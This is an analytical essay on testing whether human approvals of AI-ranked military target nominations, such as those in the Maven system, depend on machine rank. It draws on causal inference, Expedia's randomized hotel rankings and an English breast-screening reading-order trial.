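# Auditing human approval records for dependence on machine rank

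## Ranked target queues and what approval records can show

Target nomination software searches intelligence data for possible military targets and presents each one, called a *nomination*, to a person who approves or rejects it. If the software also orders the nominations, the reviewer works down a *queue*, and a nomination's position in it is its *rank*. US forces used nomination software on a large scale against Iran in 2026, and commanders have answered concerns about it by pointing out that people still make the final decision.

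It is hard to tell how much that answer is worth. If reviewers approve most of what the machine ranks high and reject most of what it ranks low, they may be following the machine, or they may be reading the evidence carefully and agreeing with a machine that sorts well. The *approval record*, the stored data on what each reviewer saw, when, and what they decided, can look identical in both cases. Telling the two apart requires working out whether the machine's rank caused the decisions, and researchers have studied versions of this problem in hotel search, cancer screening, college admissions and bail.

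### From detection to approval in Maven

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to search drone video automatically. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The fullest public account of how it works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

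Maven combines many data feeds (179 at US Central Command in 2024) into one map. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone feeds, label what they find, and put a yellow box around each potential target on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detected target, compares available nearby aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result in the same interface. Maven also uses language models. A former technology chief of the program told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time.

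Human approval takes several forms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, quotes him at the head of a report on these systems. Rozouvan, in *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes, describes trials in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. A Palantir representative gave Janes an example in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile.

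The published figures on target volume measure different things. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. CSIS puts the count for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures for how many targets Maven could process, around 1,000 a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. A processed target was not necessarily struck, and a person may not have reviewed it. If people did review all 5,000, one would come up every 17 seconds around the clock, and a team with twenty reviewers always on duty could give each nomination a little under six minutes. Twenty is roughly the size of the army targeting cell that, according to CSIS, used Maven in exercises to match a cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. In *Written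 Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". None of these figures shows how many targets were rejected, which an auditor would want to know first.

### What is known about ranking

The evidence that Maven gives reviewers a ranked list of targets is weaker than the press coverage might suggest. CSIS documents an algorithm that ranks the assets that could carry out a given strike, not the targets. The phrase "tip and queue" in Stanley's statement refers to alerting analysts when an object of interest appears in a video feed, and the statement contains nothing about ranked target lists.

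Klare makes the most specific public claim, that commanders can generate target lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. He gives no source. The Foreign Policy commentary *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes AI tools helping to "prioritize targets" in Iran but gives no further detail. A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, mentions software that presents commanders with ranked courses of action, but it is describing a whole class of systems.

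A ranked target queue in Maven is therefore plausible, and the press has reported one, but documentation is missing. None of these accounts says whether a reviewer would see a numerical score, a *tier* (a labelled group such as high, medium or low priority), or nothing beside each entry. An audit would still be useful if Maven ranked nothing, because every list has some order, even if it is only newest first, and a reviewer gets to some entries before others. The *display order* is the order in which the reviewer sees the nominations. It can differ from the machine's rank, for instance when someone filters the list by region.

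### The testimony of September 2026

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). They appear to have testified at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body in the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among its concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Human Rights Watch had taken a firmer position before the summer in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*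 (2026), which called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

The public evidence behind the worry is mostly anecdote and inference from speed. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was skeptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Just Security, a law and policy journal, asks how much scrutiny anyone could have given to more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. These are good reasons to investigate, but none of them measures how carefully people review targets. Someone who accepts two hundred nominations in a row may have stopped reading them, or the nominations may all have been good.

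Outsiders cannot currently check whether human approvals depend on machine rank, and it is not obvious that the Pentagon can. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when the department was pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. An organization that cannot determine whether AI was involved cannot test whether machine rank influenced approvals, so what it logs matters as much as any statistical method. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not fill this gap because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not cover software that recommends targets for people to approve.

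### The audit question

The question needs a definition that separates following the machine from agreeing with it. Let Y_i(k) be the decision on nomination i if the reviewer sees it at rank k: 1 for approval, 0 for rejection. The same nomination has another value, Y_i(k′), for the decision it would get at some other rank k′. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*, a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. The *rank effect* between k and k′ is the average, over all nominations, of

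Y_i(k) − Y_i(k′).

Each nomination appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its *merit*, meaning everything about it that should affect approval, cancels out. A reviewer who ignores the queue and always reaches the same verdict on the same file has a rank effect of zero, even if the verdicts closely match the machine's order.

Each nomination gets one decision at one rank, so the record contains only one of the two values. An example with four invented nominations from different days shows how much that can matter. The two middle columns contain information that nobody could have in practice.

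| Nomination | Decision if at rank 5 | Decision if at rank 50 | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | approve | 5 |
| B | approve | reject | 50 |
| C | reject | reject | 50 |
| D | approve | approve | 5 |

The reviewer would approve three of the four at rank 5 and two of the four at rank 50, so the rank effect is 25 percentage points, all of it due to B. But the record contains two approvals at rank 5 and two rejections at rank 50, so an auditor who subtracts one recorded approval rate from the other gets an effect of 100 points.

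In general, the gap in a record is the sum of two parts. Writing E for an average:

observed gap = E[Y(k) − Y(k′), for nominations the machine put at k] + (E[Y(k′), for nominations put at k] − E[Y(k′), for nominations put at k′]).

The first part is a real effect of rank on the nominations that got rank k. The second part, called *confounding*, compares two different groups of nominations at the same rank, so it can only come from differences in merit or circumstances. The better a ranker (the model or rule that scores and orders the nominations) works, the more confounding it creates.

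The definition leaves open two choices that an auditor has to make before counting anything. The first is how to treat nominations that nobody opens. Counting them as not approved includes the effect of being skipped in the rank effect, while dropping them limits it to nominations that someone read. The second is how to account for the other nominations in the queue. Moving one nomination up moves others down, and a middling nomination may look better right after three poor ones. If so, Y_i(k) has no single value until the auditor also specifies the rest of the queue.

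### A 36-point gap with no rank effect

In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 nominations, half are strong and half are weak. Reviewers approve 90% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones regardless of rank, so by construction rank has no effect on their decisions. The ranker sorts the nominations fairly well, with strong ones making up 80% of the top half of the queue and 20% of the bottom half.

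| | Strong | Weak | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 400 (360 approved) | 100 (30 approved) | 390 | 78% |
| Bottom 500 | 100 (90 approved) | 400 (120 approved) | 210 | 42% |

The record shows approval rates of 78% at the top of the queue and 42% at the bottom, and the 36-point gap is entirely due to confounding. A critic could cite these figures as evidence of rubber-stamping, or a defender as evidence that reviewers and the machine independently recognize good targets. The defender would be right here, but no one could tell that from the two percentages alone.

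If the auditor knows which nominations are strong and compares only nominations of equal merit, the gap disappears, because the approval rate in both halves is 90% for strong nominations and 30% for weak ones. But auditors rarely know which nominations are strong. Suppose a second analyst grades every nomination after the fact and is right 80% of the time, at any rank. Among nominations graded strong, the top half now contains 320 that really are strong and 20 that are weak, with an approval rate of about 86%. The bottom half contains 80 of each, with an approval rate of 60%, which leaves a gap of 26 points. The gap is the same size among nominations graded weak. Adjusting for these grades therefore removes only about a quarter of a gap that was entirely spurious. This is the main reason to prefer methods that break the link between rank and merit over methods that try to measure merit and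 adjust for it.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose the ranker puts fleeting nominations first, and these tend to have thin evidence, so only 40% of nominations in the top half are strong, compared with 60% in the bottom half. Reviewers approve 90% of strong nominations in either half, but they defer to high rank when the evidence is weak, approving 50% of weak nominations in the top half and 30% in the bottom half. The overall approval rate is then 66% in both halves, even though being ranked in the top half raises a weak nomination's chance of approval by 20 percentage points.

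### Four routes from rank to approval

A rank effect can come about in quite different ways, and a single number for it does not tell an organization what to fix.

The most direct is that the reviewer never reaches the item. A shift ends, or the available aircraft run out, and the bottom of the queue goes unread. Suppose the reviewers in the invented queue above give the machine's opinion no weight, and they read everything in the top half but only a random half of the items in the bottom half. Approvals in the bottom half fall from 42% to 21%, and the recorded gap grows to 57 points. The true rank effect is 30 points, because the full mix of nominations would get 60% approval at the top and 30% at the bottom.

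Rank also determines when a reviewer reads a file. Stanley's statement describes analysts who spent sixteen-hour days on drone video, and lists human fatigue among the reasons for building Maven. A reviewer near the end of a shift may miss things, or may have become better at spotting them after a hundred similar images. Either way, the display order can change the decision even if the screen shows no rank or score.

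A reviewer can also take the score or tier itself as evidence. Someone looking at an ambiguous image next to a score of 0.92 may reasonably conclude that the machine has detected something. People usually mean this effect when they talk about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though whether reviewers rely on it too much is still an open question.

Finally, a tier may carry a recommended action, so a reviewer who disagrees has to override a default and perhaps explain why. This can change decisions even among reviewers who don't trust the score, because it changes how much effort a rejection takes.

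These routes call for different tests. Shuffling the display order while keeping the scores visible detects the effects of skipping and timing. Hiding the scores while keeping the order detects their use as evidence, provided any recommendations stay visible. An organization that finds a large effect from skipping needs more reviewers or a shorter queue, because retraining people to distrust the machine would not reduce skipping.

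### Dependence and error

A rank effect can reflect good judgment, because a good score is information. In the earlier queue, 80% of nominations in the top half are strong, compared with 20% in the bottom half. A perfectly ambiguous file is as likely to come from a weak nomination as from a strong one, so a reviewer who knows how well the ranker sorts should put the chance that the nomination is strong at 80% if it is in the top half and 20% if it is in the bottom half. If the standard for approval is 70%, the reviewer should approve the nomination in the top half and reject it in the bottom half. The rank effect for that file is as large as it can be, and a reviewer who ignored the rank would make worse decisions.

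The argument depends on conditions that may well fail in practice. The score has to contain information that the file does not. If the ranker computed it from the same image the reviewer is looking at, a reviewer who uses both counts the same evidence twice. An image that should move the reviewer from even odds to 80% would then move them to 94%. The rank also has to be about the thing the reviewer is judging. If Klare is right that Maven can order targets by strategic importance, a high place in that order is no evidence that the building has been correctly identified. It may still be a legitimate consideration in approval, since the law of armed conflict requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage.

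The purpose of human review also affects how much dependence is acceptable. Reviewers should use a good score if the aim is the most accurate decision, but dependence on even a good score is a problem if the aim is to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose the machine passes 10% of bad nominations and a reviewer working independently also passes 10%. Together they let through 1%. If the reviewer instead approves whatever the machine has passed, they let through 10%, the same as the machine alone. Cooper's assurance about final decisions is consistent with either purpose.

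The absence of a rank effect does not prove that review is sound either. A reviewer who accepts everything has Y_i(k) = 1 at every rank, so the rank effect is zero. Manson's artillery targeter might pass a rank audit. Reviewers can also make the same mistake as the machine for reasons unrelated to rank. On February 28, 2026, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that US intelligence maps had failed to record the site's conversion from military to civilian use. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and Just Security cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. But if a machine and a reviewer both rely on the same outdated map, the reviewer can ignore the rank and still approve such a strike. Finding such errors requires independent evidence of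 what was at the target, which approval records do not contain.

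## Hotels listed in random order on Expedia

The surest way to separate rank from merit is to assign rank at random, as the travel website Expedia once did with hotels. Between November 2012 and June 2013, some people who searched for a room saw Expedia's usual list, with the hotels they were most likely to click on or book at the top. Others saw hotels in random order. Expedia released a sample of these searches for a data-mining competition, and Ursu (2018) used it in *The Power of Rankings* to measure how a hotel's position on the page affects what people do.

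Booking a room and approving a target are very different decisions, but they involve similar steps. A ranker orders a list, and a person opens some entries to learn more, then accepts or declines what they find.

### The experiment

The released data contained 9.9 million listings, each representing one hotel shown in one search. According to Ursu's online appendix, some prices were plainly wrong (a few exceeded $19 million a night). Ursu removed searches with such errors, searches that included any hotel under $10 or over $1,000 a night, and destinations with fewer than 50 searches. That left 4.5 million listings from 166,036 searches, an average of 27 hotels per page. The order was random in 51,510 of these searches (31%).

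The randomization seems to have worked. The share of people who got the random order was the same at every hour of the day, and they were planning similar trips to the people who got Expedia's own order. In the random lists, average star ratings, review scores and prices barely changed from the top of the page to the bottom, whereas in Expedia's order they changed a lot.

The sampling is a bigger problem. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it heavily oversampled searches that ended in a booking, especially those shown in its own default order. About 92% of the default-order searches in the data end in a booking, compared with 8% of the random-order ones, but this gap can't be used to judge Expedia's ranker. On a similar travel site, only about 3% of searches with a click led to a booking. Ursu therefore measures the position effect using only the random-order searches,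 and uses the default-order ones only to see which way confounding biases the estimate.

Keeping only searches with a click also makes the order of hotels slightly less random. A random list that happens to have an appealing hotel at the top is more likely to get a click, and so more likely to be in the data. The top hotels in the released lists may therefore be slightly better than the bottom ones. The difference is probably small, since the hotels' visible characteristics vary little with position.

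### Clicks and bookings down the page

The table gives the average change for each place further down the page, after adjusting for price, stars, reviews, location, promotions and whether the hotel belongs to a chain. The random-order figures come from Ursu's dissertation of the same name (2016), and the others come from the appendix.

| Change per place, in percentage points | Random order | Expedia's order |
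|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| Chance of a booking, once clicked | −0.001 | −0.30 |

When Expedia listed hotels in random order, a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality, so position itself caused the fall in clicks further down the list. The fall was steepest near the top. Hotels in the first five places were 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than those in 21st place or lower. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no visible difference to whether they booked it.

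In Expedia's order, both rates fall further down the list. An analyst with only those searches would have wrongly concluded that a high position makes people more willing to book a hotel they have already looked at. Adjusting for the hotel's listed characteristics would not have corrected the mistake. The adjustment shrinks the slope for clicks only from 0.31 to 0.29 points. Presumably Expedia's ranking reflected qualities that the listed characteristics miss.

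Bookings are oversampled, so their percentage-point slopes are hard to compare across the two columns. Odds are safer to compare, because oversampling multiplies the odds of a booking by roughly the same factor at every position. The two orders still differ on this measure. In Expedia's order, the odds that someone books a hotel they have clicked on are about 18% lower ten places further down. In random order, they are essentially unchanged, with a margin of error of about 4% either way.

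Ursu also puts a dollar value on position, using a model in which people see the list for free but pay a cost in effort to click on a hotel and learn the rest. The cost of clicking on the hotel in position p is

cost = exp(k + δp),

where k sets the general level of effort and δ is how fast it grows down the page. The model also estimates how much people dislike paying more, so it can convert a change in effort into dollars. In the published version, moving a hotel down one place adds the equivalent of $1.92 on average.

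Most earlier estimates, from data without random variation, were higher. The dissertation cites one study with a range of $7.76 to $35.32 and another that found $6.24, though a third found only about 25 cents. Confounding would inflate estimates in this way, but the studies also used different data and models, and the dissertation's own version of the model gave $2.64 instead of $1.92, so the comparison of the two orders within Expedia is better evidence of the bias.

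### Which hotels gain from a high position

An average position effect can hide large differences between hotels. Greminger (2021, revised 2026), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, reanalyzed the random-order searches, letting the effect vary with each hotel's characteristics. Moving up one place raised the chance of a click by 0.14 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to 0.25 points. It was 0.19 points for a hotel at the 10th percentile of price and less than 0.07 points for one at the 90th. More generally, the hotels that people were already most likely to click on or book gained the most from a high position.

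This makes sense if position mainly determines whether people notice a hotel. Few people book a bad hotel wherever it appears, so a low position hurts it less than it hurts a good hotel, which loses many customers who would have wanted it. In the invented target queue, where half of the bottom files went unread, the rank effect of 30 percentage points likewise averages 45 points for strong nominations (90% approved at the top, 45% at the bottom) and 15 points for weak ones (30% and 15%).

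An auditor could use this pattern to work out how rank is affecting approvals, which the average effect alone may not show. If reviewers are skipping files, the effect should be largest for the nominations they would most readily approve. If they are treating a high score as evidence, it should be largest for borderline nominations, because the score adds little when the file is already clear.

### The trouble with looking only at clicked hotels

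The finding that position does not affect bookings after a click is the most interesting one for an audit, and also the least secure. The hotels were listed in random order, but people chose which ones to click on, so looking only at clicked hotels undoes the randomization. If people click on almost anything near the top but only on unusually appealing hotels near the bottom, the clicked hotels in 3rd place are not comparable to those in 30th.

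A made-up example shows how this could produce a flat booking rate even if position matters. Suppose half of the hotels people click on at the top of the list are appealing and half are plain, while three quarters of those they click on at the bottom are appealing. Suppose also that people are a fifth less likely to book a given hotel if they found it at the bottom.

| | Appealing hotels clicked | Plain hotels clicked | Booking rate after a click |
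|---|---|---|---|
| Top of page | 500 (75 booked) | 500 (25 booked) | 10% |
| Bottom of page | 300 (36 booked) | 100 (4 booked) | 10% |

The better mix of hotels at the bottom exactly offsets the lower willingness to book. The people may differ too, since someone who clicks on the 30th hotel may be more patient or more determined to book.

Ursu's main defence is that the booking rate stays flat after adjusting for the hotels' characteristics, and also when looking only at destinations with few hotels or only at long lists. These checks help, but adjusting for stars and price cannot rule out that hotels clicked at the bottom of the list looked better in ways the data do not record, such as a good photograph.

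Greminger objects that the flat booking rate does not fit Ursu's model. If people see the whole list and clicking takes more effort lower down, they should click on a low hotel only when it looks unusually promising. Hotels clicked near the bottom should then be booked at a higher rate than those clicked near the top, but the rates are the same. Greminger's explanation is that people stop scrolling. Someone who never sees the 30th hotel cannot click on it, and someone who does see it judges it much as they would have at the top. The hotels people click on would then be similar at every position, and a flat booking rate would suggest that position does not affect whether people book a hotel once they have clicked on it.

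A model based on scrolling reproduces the fall in bookings down the page better than one based on the effort of clicking, although it fits the fall in clicks less well. It is also simpler, because the other model requires two opposing effects to cancel along the whole page. For hotels, Ursu's conclusion is probably right. The scrolling model is not conclusive, though, because people who scroll a long way often have not yet found anything they like.

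### The opaque-offer test

Ursu ran another test of why people click less on hotels lower in the list. They may not bother to go that far, or they may assume that Expedia has put the worse hotels there. Expedia usually reserves the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd places for *opaque offers*, advertisements for an unnamed hotel at a discount. When an offer takes 5th place, the fifth hotel moves down to 6th. It is still the fifth hotel in the ranking, so people should expect the same quality from it, but it takes slightly more effort to reach.

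The fifth hotel's click rate was 1.8 percentage points lower when an offer pushed it down, or 2.1 points lower after adjusting for the hotel's characteristics. Ursu concludes that position affects clicks through effort rather than expectations.

This test is weaker than the main experiment. Nearly 99% of people saw offers, so the comparison group is tiny, and the 2.1-point drop has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Expedia also did not assign the offers at random. In the random-order searches, people who saw an offer were booking about 16 days further ahead than people who did not, and those with a purchase history had paid about $74 more for past hotels. Ursu argues that an algorithm targeting bargain hunters would have produced the opposite pattern, so the offers probably depended on which rooms were available. But availability can depend on how far ahead people book. The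 drop is also surprisingly large for a single place, since clicks in that part of the page otherwise fall by less than one point per place. Some people may have clicked on the advertisement instead, but the data do not record those clicks.

Even a perfect version of this test would only show why people click. The hotels they clicked on at the top of the list would still not be comparable with those they clicked on at the bottom.

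### Opening a file and approving it

A reviewer working through a target queue also makes two decisions that rank can affect separately. Let O_i(k) be 1 if the reviewer opens nomination i at rank k and 0 otherwise, and let A_i(k) be 1 if the reviewer would approve it at that rank after opening it. If approval requires opening the file, then

Y_i(k) = O_i(k) × A_i(k).

With random order, an auditor can estimate the effect of rank on opening by comparing opening rates across ranks, and the effect on Y_i by comparing approval rates, as long as unopened nominations count as not approved. The effect on A_i is harder to estimate because the record contains A_i only for opened files, and reviewers may choose those files differently at different ranks. An auditor who drops the unopened files has the same problem as someone who studies only clicked hotels.

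The simplest solution is to have reviewers open every file in the shuffled part of the queue. The files they judge at each rank are then comparable, and any remaining difference in approvals arises after they open the files.

Expedia's flat booking rate across ranks is no reason to expect human approvals to be independent of machine rank. Travellers know what they want from a hotel and can look for it in the photographs, while a reviewer judging an ambiguous image may find the machine's opinion much more useful.

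### The cost of a random order

Full randomization gives the cleanest estimate because it makes rank independent of merit, including unmeasured merit. The confounding term in the audit question is then zero on average, so the difference in approval rates between any two places in the queue estimates the effect of rank. The auditor does not need a model of how reviewers search or a second analyst to grade the files.

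Shuffling gives users a worse list. The released data cannot show how much worse because of the way Expedia sampled bookings, but Greminger simulated the difference. Expedia's order produced 1.8% more bookings than a random one and was worth $2.15 to each person who booked. An order designed to benefit customers would have produced 12% more bookings and been worth $12.20. Shuffling therefore did Expedia's customers little harm, mainly because Expedia's ranking was not very good, and it would do more harm where the ranking is better.

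Shuffling could do much more serious harm in a target queue. The invented queue has 500 strong and 500 weak nominations, and reviewers have time to read 750. In the machine's order, they miss 50 strong nominations and approve 90 weak ones. If someone shuffles the whole queue and reviewers still read 750, they miss 125 strong nominations and approve about 112 weak ones. The audit itself would lead to about 22 more approvals of weak targets.

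Reviewers who know the order is random have no reason to defer to it, so the shuffle will detect skipping and fatigue but not trust in the machine. If they aren't told, they may rely on a meaningless ranking while making decisions about real strikes. Search engines have limited the harm from shuffling by swapping only two results at a time, and a targeting organization could similarly shuffle only small groups of comparable nominations.

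## Mammograms read in opposite orders in English screening

Reversing a list also breaks the link between position and merit, and it does little harm if someone will read the whole list anyway. The English breast screening program reversed lists in CO-OPS (Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in Screening), a trial of more than a million women.

Two experts, known as readers, separately examine X-ray images of each woman's breasts and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Readers work through the images in batches, normally in the order of the women's appointments.

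Only one of the four ways rank can affect approval is possible in this setting. Readers look at every woman's images, the appointment order doesn't indicate who has cancer, and no machine recommends an answer. A woman's place in the batch can therefore affect the decision only through when the reader gets to her.

### The trial

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) set out the hypothesis in advance in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. They were worried about the *vigilance decrement*, a tendency to miss more as a monotonous task goes on, which researchers first noticed in radar operators during the Second World War. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, their attention is lowest for the same women. If one reads the batch in reverse, the women at each end get one fresh reader. That reader should catch some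 cancers that the other misses, which would produce more disagreements and, after arbitration, more detected cancers.

Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forward, both backward, the first forward and the second backward, or the first backward and the second forward. The both-backward arrangement was included to keep readers from guessing which group they were in.

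Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported results for 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches at 46 screening centers. The median batch had 35 women.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The researchers designed the trial to detect five extra cancers per 10,000 women. The 95% confidence interval runs from two fewer to four more, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

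The order still affected individual decisions. Individual readers recalled 6.4% of women in first place in a batch and 4.6% of those in 40th place, with no visible change in the rate of cancers detected. This effect didn't show in the totals because reversing a batch moves the extra recalls to different women without changing how many there are. The two readers' final joint decisions could still have changed if both tended to recall the same women early in the batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the readers often picked different women, because readers differ in caution and in which abnormalities they notice.

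A targeting organization could make the same mistake if it reversed its queue, saw reviewers approve as many nominations as before, and concluded that the order had no effect. The order could still have changed which nominations they approved, so the organization would have to check whether reviewers approved the same kinds of nominations more often near the start of the queue.

### Recall over a long session

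Many readers read several batches without a break. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's time stamps to join these batches into sessions, starting a new session whenever a reader had entered no decision for 20 minutes. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, and adjusted for each woman's age and whether she was being screened for the first time.

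| Place in session | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers worked faster and recalled nearly a third fewer women by the end of a long session. In a program that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 women, nearly all without cancer.

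The researchers found no loss of *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that readers catch, though a small loss is hard to rule out. They counted a cancer as missed if symptoms revealed it within three years of the screening. They estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five women read, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 100 women, the odds fall by about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise.

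An earlier study in Norway followed 148 radiologists reading images from 610,104 women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that false alarms there fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and detected cancers fell by 5%. A 5% fall is well within the English study's range of uncertainty, so the two results may be consistent, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues present the fall in detected cancers as a contrast with their own result.

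The Norwegian evidence is also weaker because nobody randomized the order. Radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later, or women at higher risk may have been more common in the first half of a batch. The study left out cancers the radiologists missed, so it could not measure sensitivity.

### Why opposite orders rule out case mix

If clinics tend to give early appointments to women whose images look more suspicious, a reader who goes through the batch in appointment order will recall fewer women as the batch goes on, even if time on task has no effect. A reader who goes through it in reverse reaches the suspicious images late, so that reader's recall rate should rise. In a batch of 40, for example, the woman with the third appointment is third for the first reader and 38th for the second.

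The table shows what each explanation predicts, with invented recall rates for the first and second halves of each reader's work.

| Cause of the decline | Forward reader | Backward reader |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix only | 6%, then 4% | 4%, then 6% |
| Time on task only | 6%, then 4% | 6%, then 4% |
| Equal parts of both | 6%, then 4% | 5%, then 5% |

The backward reader's figures differ between the explanations, but the forward reader's are the same in every row, so someone with only the forward reader's record could not tell the explanations apart.

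In symbols, let m_p be how readily readers recall the women with appointment p, and let f(q) be the effect of coming qth in the reading order. In a batch of n women, the recall rates for appointment p are

forward: m_p + f(p)

backward: m_p + f(n + 1 − p).

Subtracting a mammogram's result in one reading order from its result in the other leaves f(p) − f(n + 1 − p), because the woman's characteristics cancel out, including unmeasured ones. In the English data, recall and reading time both fell as reading progressed, in 534,108 forward readings and 524,908 backward ones, so case mix cannot explain the declines.

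Reading a batch in opposite orders compares its two ends well but reveals little about the middle, since the 20th woman out of 40 is 21st from the other end. The published comparison also stops at the 60th place. Software randomized the direction within each batch but not the order in which readers read the batches, so the evidence for a further decline between the 100th and 200th woman depends more on statistical adjustment than on randomization.

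An organization can use this method with one reviewer per file if software picks the direction of each queue at random. Reversing a queue is risky, though, because reviewers may not finish it. In the invented queue of 1,000 nominations, reviewers with time for only 750 would miss about 200 strong ones if they started from the bottom, four times as many as if they followed the machine's order. Even if they finish, reversing the queue delays the top-ranked nominations, which may be the most urgent.

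### Readers, breaks and moved cases

Reversing the order balances the women at each position but not the readers, who decide when to stop. Those who work longest make most of the decisions at late positions, so if they also recall the fewest women, the average recall rate would fall over a session even if no individual reader's rate changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked for this by looking only at sessions of at least a given length, so that the same readers contributed at every position up to that length. Recall and reading time declined whatever minimum they chose.

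The main analysis uses only the first reader's decisions, because at most centers the second reader could see them. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues used the trial's data to estimate how seeing the first decision affects the second reader (*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021). When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, a second reader who could see that decision recalled her 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for one who could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference.

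The centers that hid decisions were not chosen at random, and their first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled slightly fewer women than first readers elsewhere. Some of the difference may therefore come from other features of the centers rather than from hiding decisions. It is still plausible that readers give weight to a colleague's verdict, as they might to a machine's score.

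The researchers counted a gap of at least 20 minutes as a break, but they found the same pattern with minimums from 10 minutes to 8 hours. Readers began by recalling about 5% of women after at least 8 hours away and 4.7% after at least 20 minutes, so a short break seems to undo only part of the decline.

Readers could also skip a case and come back to it. The trial's planners expected this to affect about 0.2% of cases, but readers took nearly 8% out of the intended order. The 2024 analysis left these cases out, and including them did not change the conclusions. The researchers could check this only because they had adapted the software to record when readers departed from the order. An auditor with the machine's rank but not the display order would have had the wrong position for nearly 8% of cases.

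### A change in threshold

A reader who recalls fewer women may have become better at recognizing harmless images, or may simply want stronger evidence before saying yes. *Signal detection theory*, a standard way of analyzing such judgments, separates the two. It assumes that each image gives the reader some impression of how suspicious it is, and that the reader says yes when the impression is above a threshold. The ability to tell the two kinds of image apart is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the threshold is measured by the *criterion*, c:

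d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher c means more reluctance to say yes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that c rose over a session with no corresponding change in d′. They attribute this to readers demanding stronger evidence and ending their search of each image sooner as the session goes on.

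A change in threshold alone does not fit perfectly with an unchanged sensitivity. Readers wrongly recalled 4.7% of women without cancer in the first 30 cases of a working day and 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. If they caught 80% of cancers at the start, their d′ was about 2.52. If only their threshold then changed, they would catch about 76% in the later cases. To keep catching 80%, they would need a d′ of about 2.65. The English data are probably not precise enough to decide between these possibilities. A fall from 80% to 76% would mean detecting 5% fewer cancers, which is about the loss the Norwegian study found.

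The researchers reasonably suggest that the loss might be smaller than this in England, because readers there may recall women on such slight evidence that the ones they stop recalling hardly ever have cancer. The English program did find about twice as many cancers per thousand women as the Norwegian one, although the women's risk and the time between screenings also differed.

A change in reviewers' threshold for approval could easily mislead someone auditing a target queue. If reviewers work from the top of the machine's list and become more reluctant to approve as they go, they will approve low-ranked nominations less often even if they never look at the rank. The record would look like deference to the machine, but a rest break in the middle of the queue might change the pattern.

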